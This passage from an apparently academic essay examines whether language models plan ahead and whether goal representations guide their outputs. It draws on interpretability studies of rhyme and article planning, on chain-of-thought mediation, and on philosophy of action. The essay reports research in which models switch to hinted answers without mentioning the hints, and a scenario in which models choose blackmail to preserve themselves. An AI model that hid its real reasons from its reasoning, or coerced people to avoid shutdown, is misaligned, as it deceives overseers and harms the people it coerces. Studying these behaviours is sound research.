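*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a couplet completed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced which learned features contributed to "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

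They then suppressed both features and injected one for "green", which they had found in another poem. The edit changed the prediction for the last word only when they made it at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features that typically precede a comparison, which raised the probability of "like". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

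In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. Some of the new lines lead up to the word, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but a line about a chatbot became "who tried to be helpful and green", so the model can end on an injected word without writing text that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how much the changed words contributed to the ending. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan.

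### "An" before "accountant"

The text that leads to a planned word can be as short as an article. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models descriptions to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. In cases that required "an", the model with 14 billion parameters wrote it more than 80% of the time, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always wrote "a".

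In the larger models, the researchers found that features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where the model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had chosen the wrong article. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and which the models may write by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

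The "accountant" feature could raise "an" over "a" in two ways. It could affect the output directly, if its direction in the residual stream happened to raise the logit for "an". Some other part of the model would then only need to detect that an article comes next and raise the logits for both "a" and "an". Or the feature could activate later features that specifically promote "an".

To separate these routes, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again while freezing the model's other features. Holding the later features at their baseline values isolates the pure direct effect. If the noun features had written straight to the output, the result would have been about the same as before. Instead, setting them to zero did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt about as often as it helped. The direct effect is too weak to explain the original result, so most of the influence must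 pass through later features. The test does not show that those features do more than look up the article that goes with a noun, and whether such a lookup counts as guidance is a further question.

The direct route is sometimes stronger. In a test with ten Chinese sentences, the model had to choose a measure word, which comes before a noun and depends on it, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, and freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun features promote them directly.

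A model might produce "an accountant" without planning if it treats the phrase as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. They found similar features for the number 1, and the model is less likely to treat "is 1 dog" as a single unit.

These sentences also show that text can mediate a plan's effect only if the text influences what the model writes next. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number, even when this produced "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were much less accurate after a wrong verb, and they tended to answer 1 after "is".

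### Four runs for a couplet

In a rhyming couplet, more text separates the plan from the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. For couplets where a model had succeeded, they edited its features at the end of the first line, suppressing those for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

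To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and the one the model wrote under the edit. They gave each version to the model with and without the edit and had it supply the last word. This is the four-run design used in the booking agent example, with the edit as the treatment and the text as the mediator.

| Rhyme features | Text before the last word | Ends in the new rhyme | Ends in the original rhyme |
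|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Original | Not reported | Nearly 100% |
| Unedited | Written under the edit | Not reported | About 60% |
| Edited | Original | About the same as in the next row | Not reported |
| Edited | Written under the edit | About 40% in the larger models | Not reported |

Hanna and Ameisen scored the edited runs on the new rhyme and the unedited runs on the original one. Splitting the effect fully requires scoring all four runs on the same outcome. If that outcome is the new rhyme, the first missing value must be close to zero, because nearly all of those lines end in the original rhyme. The edit's total effect is then about 40 percentage points, and its pure direct effect is about the same, since the edit works equally well with the original text. The total indirect effect, which is the loss from restoring the original text while the edit stays on, is close to zero.

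The two edited runs differ only in the intermediate text. If the text written under the edit had helped lead to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the other text. Equal success with either text therefore suggests that the edit's influence bypasses the intermediate words. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did produce the new rhyme slightly more often after the text written under the edit.

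The second missing value matters more. It is the share of lines that end in the new rhyme when an unedited model continues the text written under the edit, and it would give the pure indirect effect. About 60% of these lines end in the original rhyme, so the share with the new rhyme could be between 0 and about 40%. If it is 0, the text does not lead to the new rhyme. If it is 30%, the text alone can lead to the new rhyme but adds nothing once the edit is on. This would be the backup pattern, with an interaction of −30 points. Finding this value would only require scoring the existing runs for the new rhyme.

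Hanna and Ameisen point out that the rate of nearly 100% is inflated because they used only couplets where the model had already rhymed. The fall to about 60% therefore may not show that the new text leads away from the original rhyme. A useful comparison would be a second line that the unedited model wrote on another attempt. If that also brought the rate down to 60%, the fall would have nothing to do with the new rhyme.

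Other experiments indicate how the rhyme could reach the last word without help from the text leading up to it. Certain features activate when the second line is about to end, and they cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyme features are. Suppressing these near-the-end features reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Strengthening them early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. So the models seem to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line instead of choosing earlier words to lead up to it.

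The edit changed the intermediate words. In the two largest models tested, the edited line diverged from the original earlier than a line sampled at random from the unedited model. But a changed line is not enough to establish backward planning, because the changes may not help lead to the planned word.

A direct effect that "bypasses the text" can still pass through the model's hidden states at the intermediate words. Typing in the original words fixes the tokens, but the model still computes new activations for them, and these can depend on the edited state at the end of the first line. The direct effect includes any such influence. To separate it, the experimenter would have to freeze the hidden states at those words as well.

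Hanna and Ameisen did find traces of planning over shorter distances. Some circuits contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features while the model continued simple children's stories, it sometimes wrote a phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained both the word and preceding text adapted to fit it.

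### Taking away the first line

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more positive, concluding that all 23 models they tested plan. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included some from the Qwen-3 family. The researchers also used a simpler edit. At a single token, they added 1.5 times the average difference between the activations for two rhyme sounds, such as those of "sick" and "pain". They chose the layer and position that worked best for each model. In all but the weakest models, the edit produced the new rhyme about as often as the model ordinarily rhymed.

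Editing the last word of the first line worked in every model, but editing the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma-3-27B result agrees with the earlier line-break study of that model.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line leads to its rhyme by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply a new last word. One model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If it still often chooses "trick" or another word with that rhyme after seeing only "And stood for years, enduring every", those words alone make the rhyme more likely. The researchers compared this rate with how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared by chance, and every model exceeded chance.

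Topic could also explain the result of that comparison. First lines that end in "light" or "night" may tend to be about similar things, and a second line about stars would favor "night" without any planning. Lines written under the edit are better evidence because the first line stays the same and only the target rhyme changes. These lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Topic could still explain some of this, since the edit is an average over words that have meanings as well as sounds. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing the words they averaged so that no single one dominated.

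Much of the preparation may also happen late in the line. With the edit toward "pain", the line about the brick house ended in "enduring sun and rain", where "sun and" is enough to make "rain" likely. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affected the prediction mainly near the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues picked four points where the edited and unedited lines diverged and copied only these two heads' outputs from the edited run into the unedited one. This recovered 59% to 93% of the edit's effect on the logit difference.

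They also tested text directly as a mediator. Gemma-3-27B read a question about 7 keys, 4 of which were lost, and had to continue an answer that began "Now there". Without an edit, it almost always continued such answers correctly, here with "are 3". With an edit toward the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. To check whether the edit changed the number only by changing the verb, the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without making the edit, and the model never answered 1. The pure indirect effect through the verb was therefore zero, so the edit must have influenced the number by another route, either alone or in combination with the verb. This question was unusually responsive, however, as the edit changed a 3 to a 1 in only 9% of runs on average.

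### Why the conclusions differ

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets at 14 billion parameters, while Maar and colleagues found it at 1 billion. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model produced the new rhyme at these invented rates:

| | Original text | Text written under the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2% | 25% |
| Edited | 40% | 40% |

Maar and colleagues' test corresponds to the first row. Without the edit, the text raises the rate from 2% to 25%, so the model seems to plan backward. Hanna and Ameisen's test corresponds to the second row, where the text makes no difference. The pure indirect effect is 23 percentage points and the total indirect effect is zero, because the text matters only when the model has no better source for the rhyme.

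We cannot combine the published results into such a table because the two studies used different edits and prompts. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line, so nothing in their unedited runs favored a rival rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept it, so the original rhyme competed in their unedited runs with whatever the new text suggested. Running all four combinations on the same couplets, with and without the first line, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

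The studies also set different thresholds. Maar and colleagues count a rate slightly above chance as backward planning, even if the model could have reached the rhyme equally well from another line. Hanna and Ameisen look for text that suits the new rhyme better than the original text does. The first standard is enough to show that a plan leaves some trace in the words, but the second comes closer to showing that the model reaches its rhyme through them. The second standard can still miss a contribution that the edit makes redundant.

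Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a third criterion, which requires a feature that points toward one specific future word. Suppressing that feature early must change the next token and at least one word in between, and remove the future word from the text. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no group of features met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised. This criterion is stricter than the one Maar and colleagues use, because it requires the model to represent a particular word rather than a group of rhyming words. When Maar and colleagues tried to switch between the endings "light" and "night", they changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.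 Nainani and colleagues' criterion is looser than the other two in another respect, because the words in between only have to change and need not make the planned word more likely.

Over longer stretches of text, it is harder to tell a plan from what the model has already written. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, collected 2,000 stories from four models and used probes to predict the type of coming events, such as a change in the relations between characters. The probes beat a simple baseline for at least four events ahead, but only for the next event did they beat predictors that saw just the story so far. Adding a direction from one of the probes changed the mix of events in one model but not in another, although the probes worked about as well in both. The edit was also applied at every token, so its effect could be a constant push toward certain events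 instead of an early plan that shapes later text.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can also be a mediator. The treatment is then something that favors a particular answer, and the goal is to measure how much of its effect passes through the written reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used hints as the treatment. In one version, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, B. Models often switch to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, which some researchers take as a sign that the reasoning is only for show. Zaman and Srivastava asked whether such reasoning still carries part of the hint's effect. Let p(prompt, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer for a given combination of prompt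 and reasoning. They averaged two differences over many questions:

direct effect = p(hinted, unhinted) − p(unhinted, unhinted)

indirect effect = p(unhinted, hinted) − p(unhinted, unhinted)

"Hinted" reasoning is what the model wrote when the hint was in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava call these natural effects. Both start from the run without a hint, so they are the pure versions. The remaining combination, p(hinted, hinted), is the ordinary run with the hint, so reporting the interaction would need little extra work.

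With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three smaller models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger when a tag in the prompt's metadata gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the prompt only marked the answer with black squares, as it had marked the correct answers in its examples. In Qwen-3-32B, which is trained to reason at length, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect. The reasoning the model wrote after seeing that hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the direct and indirect effects may partly cancel.

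These results show that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, but there are two complications. The language model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint had a recall of only 31%, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning it probably did. The inserted reasoning can also end by stating its conclusion, such as "so the answer is B", which lets the model copy the answer without using any of the argument before it.

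In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) transferred a model's reasoning from a prompt with a hint to one without it, a sentence at a time, to avoid relying on the conclusion. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the hint made a reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

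The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so the effect did not come only from a final statement of the answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. However, the researchers selected reasoning that had reached the hinted answer, which would favor that answer whatever had caused it. Transplanting unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise is specific to the hint.

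A goal that the reasoning states openly may have little effect. Macar and colleagues also studied four models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. A model may repeat the idea of self-preservation after a sentence about it is deleted, so the researchers regenerated the reasoning until the idea was absent from the rest of it. This barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or the other possible actions, while removing sentences that formed a plan changed it more. The stated wish to survive was therefore not an important mediator. An unstated goal could still have acted through the models' hidden states, which this method leaves untouched.

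Hints differ from goals in an important way, because a hint names the answer and leaves nothing to select. In the booking agent, the treatment would be the customer's request, and the reasoning would have to connect it to the prices and times on the list. The experimenter would collect reasoning for both requests on the same list, cut it off before it names a courier, and combine each piece with each request. Suppose the agent then books Birch, the faster courier, at these rates:

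| Request | Reasoning written for "cheapest" | Reasoning written for "fastest" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 2% | 60% |
| Fastest | 30% | 98% |

Switching the request has a total effect of 96 percentage points. The pure indirect effect through the written reasoning is 58 points, the pure direct effect is 28, and the interaction is 10. The direct effect includes any comparison of the couriers that the agent makes without writing it down.

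The mixed runs should be interpreted with care because an agent asked to find the cheapest courier would rarely write reasoning about speed. Macar and colleagues found that sentences from another context, or ones they had written themselves, usually had small effects on a model's decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point in its own reasoning had much larger effects. A small indirect effect could therefore mean that the agent ignored text that did not fit the request. The experimenter can check this by sampling many pieces of reasoning under the "cheapest" request, keeping the few that focus on delivery times, and testing whether they change the booking more than the transplanted text did.

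## Judging whether a goal representation guides the output

A goal can have an indirect effect on the output without steering it. In the booking agent, the indirect effect is steering, because the goal acts through a comparison of couriers, while the direct effect is a side channel that bypasses the comparison and pushes the agent toward a familiar name. But the climber's nerves are also a mediator. If someone could have kept him calm while he still had the wish, his hands would have stayed closed. The effect of the wish on his grip was therefore entirely indirect, yet he did not let go on purpose. Similarly, the planned noun "accountant" influences the article "an" mainly through later features, which may only look up the article that goes with the noun.

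The rule also fails in the other direction, because an effect is direct only relative to the chosen mediator. If a researcher chooses the wrong attention heads as the mediator, the goal's whole effect will count as direct even if it passes through a comparison of prices elsewhere in the network. The rule does hold for an effect that remains when every later part of the network is frozen, because that effect goes straight to the unembedding, which cannot compare anything.

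### Two systems with the same routes

Suppose a robot has to reach for one of two blocks, one red and one blue. The goal g is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The layout s is +1 if the red block is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The output is +1 for reaching right and −1 for reaching left. Both systems have a mediator, M, that copies the goal:

system A: output = M × s

system B: output = M

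| Goal g | Layout s | M | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (blue) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 (red) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 (blue) | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 (red) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

System A always reaches for the block it is supposed to get. System B reaches right when that block is red and left when it is blue, wherever the blocks are.

If the experimenter tests only the layout s = +1, the two systems give identical results. Switching the goal from blue to red raises the output by 2. Switching only M also raises it by 2, and switching everything except M does nothing, so both indirect effects are 2 and the direct effect and the interaction are 0. Path patching finds a single route, from the goal through M to the output. Causal scrubbing scores the hypothesis that the goal acts only through M at 100%, because every replacement prompt has the same layout.

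With s at −1, switching the goal from blue to red changes A's output by −2 and B's by +2. The effect is still entirely indirect in both systems. The difference lies in how the goal's effect depends on the layout:

(effect of the goal at s = +1) − (effect of the goal at s = −1)

This is 2 − (−2) = 4 for A and 2 − 2 = 0 for B. It is an interaction between the goal and the circumstances, so measuring it requires more than one layout. Its sign also matters, because a system that computed −M × s would score −4 and always reach for the wrong block.

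Averaging over layouts can hide how a goal guides the output. If both layouts are equally common, switching the goal changes A's output by 0 on average and B's by 2, so A's goal appears to have no effect. Multiplying the output by s corrects this, because +1 then always means reaching for the red block. With this scoring, the average effect is 2 for A and 0 for B.

The measurement for the booking agent needs the same correction. If each courier is cheaper on half of the lists, an agent that compares them properly will show almost no average change in the logit for "Birch" minus the logit for "Alder". The experimenter should instead average the change in the logit for the courier that serves the new goal minus the logit for the other courier.

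### What a change of layout leaves open

Varying the layout does not show that M represents the goal. Suppose system C has a state K that holds the chosen side, g × s, and an output that copies K. If the two runs in each patch share a layout, patching K in system C has the same effect as patching M in system A, for both layouts.

Systems A and C behave differently when the two runs have different layouts. Suppose the experimenter takes the state from a run where the goal is red and the red block is on the left, and inserts it into a run where the goal is blue and the red block is on the right. System A then reaches right, for the red block. System C reaches left, because K carried over the answer from the first run. System C did select the block that served its goal, but it did so before K, so K holds the result of that selection rather than the goal that guided it.

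This could easily happen in the booking agent. The request comes after the courier list, so the state at the last token of the request may already contain the chosen courier. Patching in that state from a run with the same list would then look like switching the goal, even if it only switched the courier. Using a run with the prices and times reversed instead would show whether the state holds the goal or the chosen courier.

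Two layouts also cannot show whether the system uses a rule or four stored answers, since a table with one entry for each combination of goal and layout gives the same outputs as multiplication. They cannot show that the system responds to the position of the blocks either. If the tray was gray whenever the red block was on the right, the system might be using the tray's color instead. Testing these possibilities requires more conditions, such as a third position or a tray whose color varies independently of the blocks' positions.

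A test of whether a system adapts to new circumstances has to introduce them before the system decides. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, treat adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed systems. Their example is Mr. Jones, who turns on a sprinkler because it makes the grass green. He would water less if he had a type of grass that needed less water, but he can't adapt to something that happens to the grass after he has settled on a policy. Overwriting the price information after the agent has compared the prices also comes too late, so an agent that fails to respond to it may still be goal-directed.

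Decades earlier, Rowland Stout had based an account of human action on adaptation. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), he claims that an action results from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is in fact practically rational. This account comes close to requiring that a goal work as it does in system A. Other philosophers have tried to say more about the link between the mental state and the movement.

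### Sensitivity to the goal

In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), Christopher Peacocke required that the agent's intention differentially explain the movement. Roughly, the intention must explain why this particular movement occurred and not a slightly different one. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes the general strategy as requiring a movement to be sensitive to the specific content of the mental state that causes it. The climber's movement fails this test because, if he had intended to loosen only his left hand, his nerves might well have made him loosen both.

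A comparison between two very different goals would miss this failure. Markus Schlosser argued that the climber's intention does not cause the movement in virtue of its content, because the nervousness that links them has no content. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that the content does matter, because an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved the climber and made his hands slip. An experimenter who switched between these two intentions would find that the movement depends on what the climber intends.

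The corresponding test for a goal representation uses several similar goals. With four couriers on the list, the experimenter could patch in states for "cheapest", "cheapest that arrives within three days" and "cheapest that arrives tomorrow", and predict a different booking for each. A state that encodes only that price matters would produce the same booking each time.

Sensitivity to the goal is still not enough to show that a goal representation guides the output, because system B has it. B's output changes whenever the goal does, and at s = +1 it always changes correctly. A network with a separate association for each of the three requests would also pass this test as long as the couriers' prices stayed the same.

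Keil objects that the sensitivity strategy relies on what would have happened with a different intention, while Davidson's causal theory can use only the attitudes that actually caused the movement. The objection is serious if the aim is to define intentional action in Davidson's terms. It does not count against using sensitivity as an experimental test, since the experimenter can rerun the same prompt with a different goal state.

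### Feedback and other people's hands

Peacocke also described a case in which sensitivity alone is not enough. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain and then stimulates the nerves to produce exactly the intended movement. If the intention had been different, the movement would have been different too, but Peacocke thought the movement was not the patient's action. He ruled out causal chains that run through another person's intentions.

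John Bishop's *Natural Agency* (1989) shows why this exclusion is too broad. Suppose an assistant merely holds together the wires that connect the patient's nerves. The chain again passes through another person's intentional action, but the patient seems to move their own body. For Bishop, what matters is who controls the movement. As *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* reports his definition, an agent performs a basic intentional action if

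- the agent has an intention to do it,
- the intention causes matching behavior through a mechanism that is sensitive to the intention's content, and
- any feedback that this mechanism uses returns to the agent's central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

The neurophysiologist case fails the last condition because information about the moving arm goes to the neurophysiologist. The assistant with the wires does not interrupt the feedback to the patient.

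Bishop's condition has faced counterexamples to both its sufficiency and its necessity. The paper on agential systems describes a case in which the neurophysiologist passes the information on to the patient, so that both brains receive it. This seems to satisfy the definition, but the neurophysiologist is still the one moving the arm. A review, *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, changes the other case so that the helper has to watch the patient's movements and adjust how firmly to hold the nerve ends. Feedback now reaches the helper, perhaps instead of the patient, but the patient seems no less in control than before.

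These objections cast doubt on including feedback in a definition, but introducing a disturbance is still a useful test. Within a single token's computation, a transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones, so a part cannot receive feedback about its own output. Feedback becomes possible once the model can read what it has written or how the outside world has responded. Bishop's condition applies only where there is feedback, so it does not rule out guidance within a single step.

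The experimenter could let the booking agent make a booking and then tell it that the chosen courier's price or delivery time has changed. If the customer asked for the cheapest delivery, the agent should switch couriers after a sharp price rise but not after an increase in delivery time. If the customer asked for the fastest, the reverse should hold. The correction has to depend on the goal state, because networks often compensate for a removed part whatever the goal, so recovery alone would be weak evidence that the goal representation guides the output.

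The neurophysiologist's problem arises in practice when agents delegate work. If the booking agent passes the request to a second model that compares the couriers, the first model's goal state influences a real selection, but the second model makes that selection. Whether the goal state steers the computation then depends on whether the claim is about the first model alone or both models together.

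### The driver who does nothing

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) shifts attention from what caused a movement to what happens during it. On this view, behavior is purposive when it would adjust to make up for interference. It is an action when the agent, rather than an independent mechanism in the agent's body, guides the adjustments. For example, the adjustment of a person's pupils to light is not an action, because the person does not guide it.

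Guidance does not require the adjustments to occur. Frankfurt describes a driver who is satisfied with the speed and direction of a car coasting downhill and never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and can do so more or less effectively.

In such a case, a goal can guide an outcome without measurably affecting it. If the driver briefly stopped caring about staying on the road, the car would continue along the same path. Similarly, a booking agent might book its usual courier, Alder, unless Alder's price exceeds the customer's limit, in which case it books Birch for 5 euros.

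| Alder's price | Booking with a limit of 10 euros | Booking with a limit of 7 euros | Effect of switching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 euros | Alder | Alder | None |
| 9 euros | Alder | Birch | Changes the booking |

At 6 euros, the total effect and the effect along every route are zero. Even the logits may not change if the part that checks the limit is inactive until the price exceeds it. A state that the network does not use would give the same result, but the experimenter can tell the two cases apart by raising Alder's price to 9 euros. A total effect of zero can mean that the network does not use the state, that the effects along two routes cancel, or that the goal did not require a different output in the circumstances tested.

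Alfred Mele objected that the driver's satisfaction presupposes some desire or intention about the car's motion, and that this state is a cause of the coasting. Di Nucci answers that Mele shows only that we can attribute an intention to coast, not that we must. The driver may intend to get home and have no intention about coasting. Di Nucci also uses Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. Sartorio argues that when a bystander fails to jump in and save a drowning child, the best causal explanation is that the bystander did not form an intention to jump in, rather than that they formed an intention to stay out.

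An absent signal can affect what an agent does. On the 6-euro list, the agent with a price limit books Alder partly because the signal for too high a price is absent. A search limited to the parts active on that list would miss this cause, but copying in the signal from a run where Alder was too expensive would reveal it.

A system's readiness to intervene may not show that its goal representation guides the output, because the safeguard may belong to something else. In *Frankfurt versus Frankfurt* (2011), Di Nucci argues that the guidance account conflicts with Frankfurt's 1969 example about responsibility. In such examples, someone is ready to make a person choose a certain way but never needs to act. The 1969 argument requires us to ignore what would have happened otherwise, but guidance consists partly in exactly that. If a separate program cancels any booking above the price limit, the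 system will recover from every disturbance even if the agent's goal state does nothing. The experimenter has to turn that program off, or change the goal state and see whether the correction changes.

### Should philosophers stop repairing the causal theory?

Di Nucci thinks that deviant chains reveal a basic fault in the causal theory that adding conditions will not fix. The climber and the gunman with the pigs both lack control, the climber over his grip and the gunman over the pigs. If control is necessary for intentional action, a suitable mental cause is not sufficient. Di Nucci admits that our reactions to these cases only suggest a control condition, because a causal theorist might account for them in another way, so he examines the repairs.

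One repair, by Mele and Paul Moser, requires the action to follow a plan contained in the intention. The gunman planned for the bullet to hit the victim in the chest, so the death by trampling does not count. Di Nucci objects that this changes the gunman's intention, and that a new deviant chain can satisfy the more detailed one. The bullet could hit the victim's chest but fail to pierce a protective vest, and the victim could fall onto a knife. Adding that detail to the plan still leaves room for another accident. Even a perfectly detailed plan does not guarantee that the gunman controls the shot, because an invisible superhero could catch a stray bullet in midair and guide it along exactly the planned path.

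Another repair adds a motor representation, a state closer to the muscles that specifies a movement in a form the motor system can carry out. Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, argues that deviance can occur there too. For example, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but the stress gives him cramps, which bring him down onto one knee so smoothly that he notices nothing wrong. The movement matches both his intention and his motor representation, but the cramps caused it. Chen suggests, following Wayne Wu, that intentions bias actions instead of producing them.

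Chen's case shows why a match between states in a network should not be treated as evidence of guidance. A researcher may find a goal state, a matching plan state and a matching output, even though something else caused the output. Patching the plan state would reveal this particular case, because the output would not change accordingly.

Di Nucci accepts that causal mechanisms make up guidance and that intentions may play some causal role in action. He argues against the idea that being caused by a mental state with the right content is what makes something an action. An experimenter can accept this criticism and still study the mechanism, but has to test for control separately from causation.

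Calling this "control" does not by itself explain anything. Keil points out that a causal theory is circular if it relies on control without analyzing it. The experimental version avoids this problem only if it replaces the word with specific predictions, such as which booking will follow when a certain price rises under a certain goal.

### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what would remove an agent's reason for acting. An agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good, provided it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway.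 But he would still want to start it if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The formal version compares the policy the agent followed, π, with an alternative, π′:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the chosen outcomes fixed as they would be under π

The chosen set of outcomes must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. This requirement excludes side effects. The definition can also fix an outcome only in some situations, so that an agent does not count as intending something that would have happened whatever the agent did.

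Suppose a customer values delivery by tomorrow at 10 euros. Birch charges 9 euros and arrives tomorrow, which gives a utility of 10 − 9 = 1. Alder charges 4 euros and arrives too late, which gives −4. If Alder were also guaranteed to arrive tomorrow, booking it would give 10 − 4 = 6. Alder would then be at least as good as Birch, so an agent that books Birch intends delivery by tomorrow. Booking Birch also brings Birch some business. If Birch were guaranteed that business anyway, booking Alder would still give only −4, so the agent did not intend to bring Birch business.

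Because we usually don't know an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues also define intention behaviorally. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with the utility-based definition if the agent maximizes expected utility under every intervention and departs from its default policy only for a strictly better result. Few real systems meet these conditions exactly.

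The video game CoinRun provides an example with the same structure as systems A and B. An agent trained in levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run to the right. Nothing in this training favored pursuing the coin over running right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so by the behavioral definition it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it.

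Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by adding sentences to its prompts. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition leads to the strange conclusion that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the added sentence may have shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless.

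Observing behavior is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but patching might be. If the researcher had found a state that represents the goal of being helpful, they could add the sentence while holding that state at the value it had without the sentence. If the model then translated the text, the sentence had probably affected the output by changing the goal. The same precaution applies whenever an experimenter varies the circumstances by editing a prompt, because the edit may also change the goal.

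The definition is less useful for cases of loss of control. In one of its test cases, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and becomes so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Ward and colleagues explain that Louis did not intend this because he did not know who the pedestrian was. But if Louis had recognized his uncle and then lost control from nerves, ignorance could not be the reason for saying that he didn't intend the killing. The definition starts from a decision and gives no way to tell a decision from a slip. It also concerns what a whole agent intends, so it cannot show that a particular internal state is responsible.

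### Is varying the circumstances enough?

The best argument that mediation analysis and varied circumstances are enough to show guidance starts from Keil's point that no physical property marks a causal chain as deviant. If guidance is not a physical ingredient, it has to lie in how the processing responds to different goals and circumstances. An experimenter can test those responses directly, whereas philosophers can only imagine the climber with another intention. Suppose that switching the goal state leads an agent to choose whatever serves the new goal on unfamiliar lists, that the effect passes through states that hold the result of a comparison, and that the agent recovers appropriately when something goes wrong. Neither nerves like the climber's nor an association between "cheapest" and Alder would produce this pattern. It is hard to say what else would have to be true for the goal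 to guide the choice.

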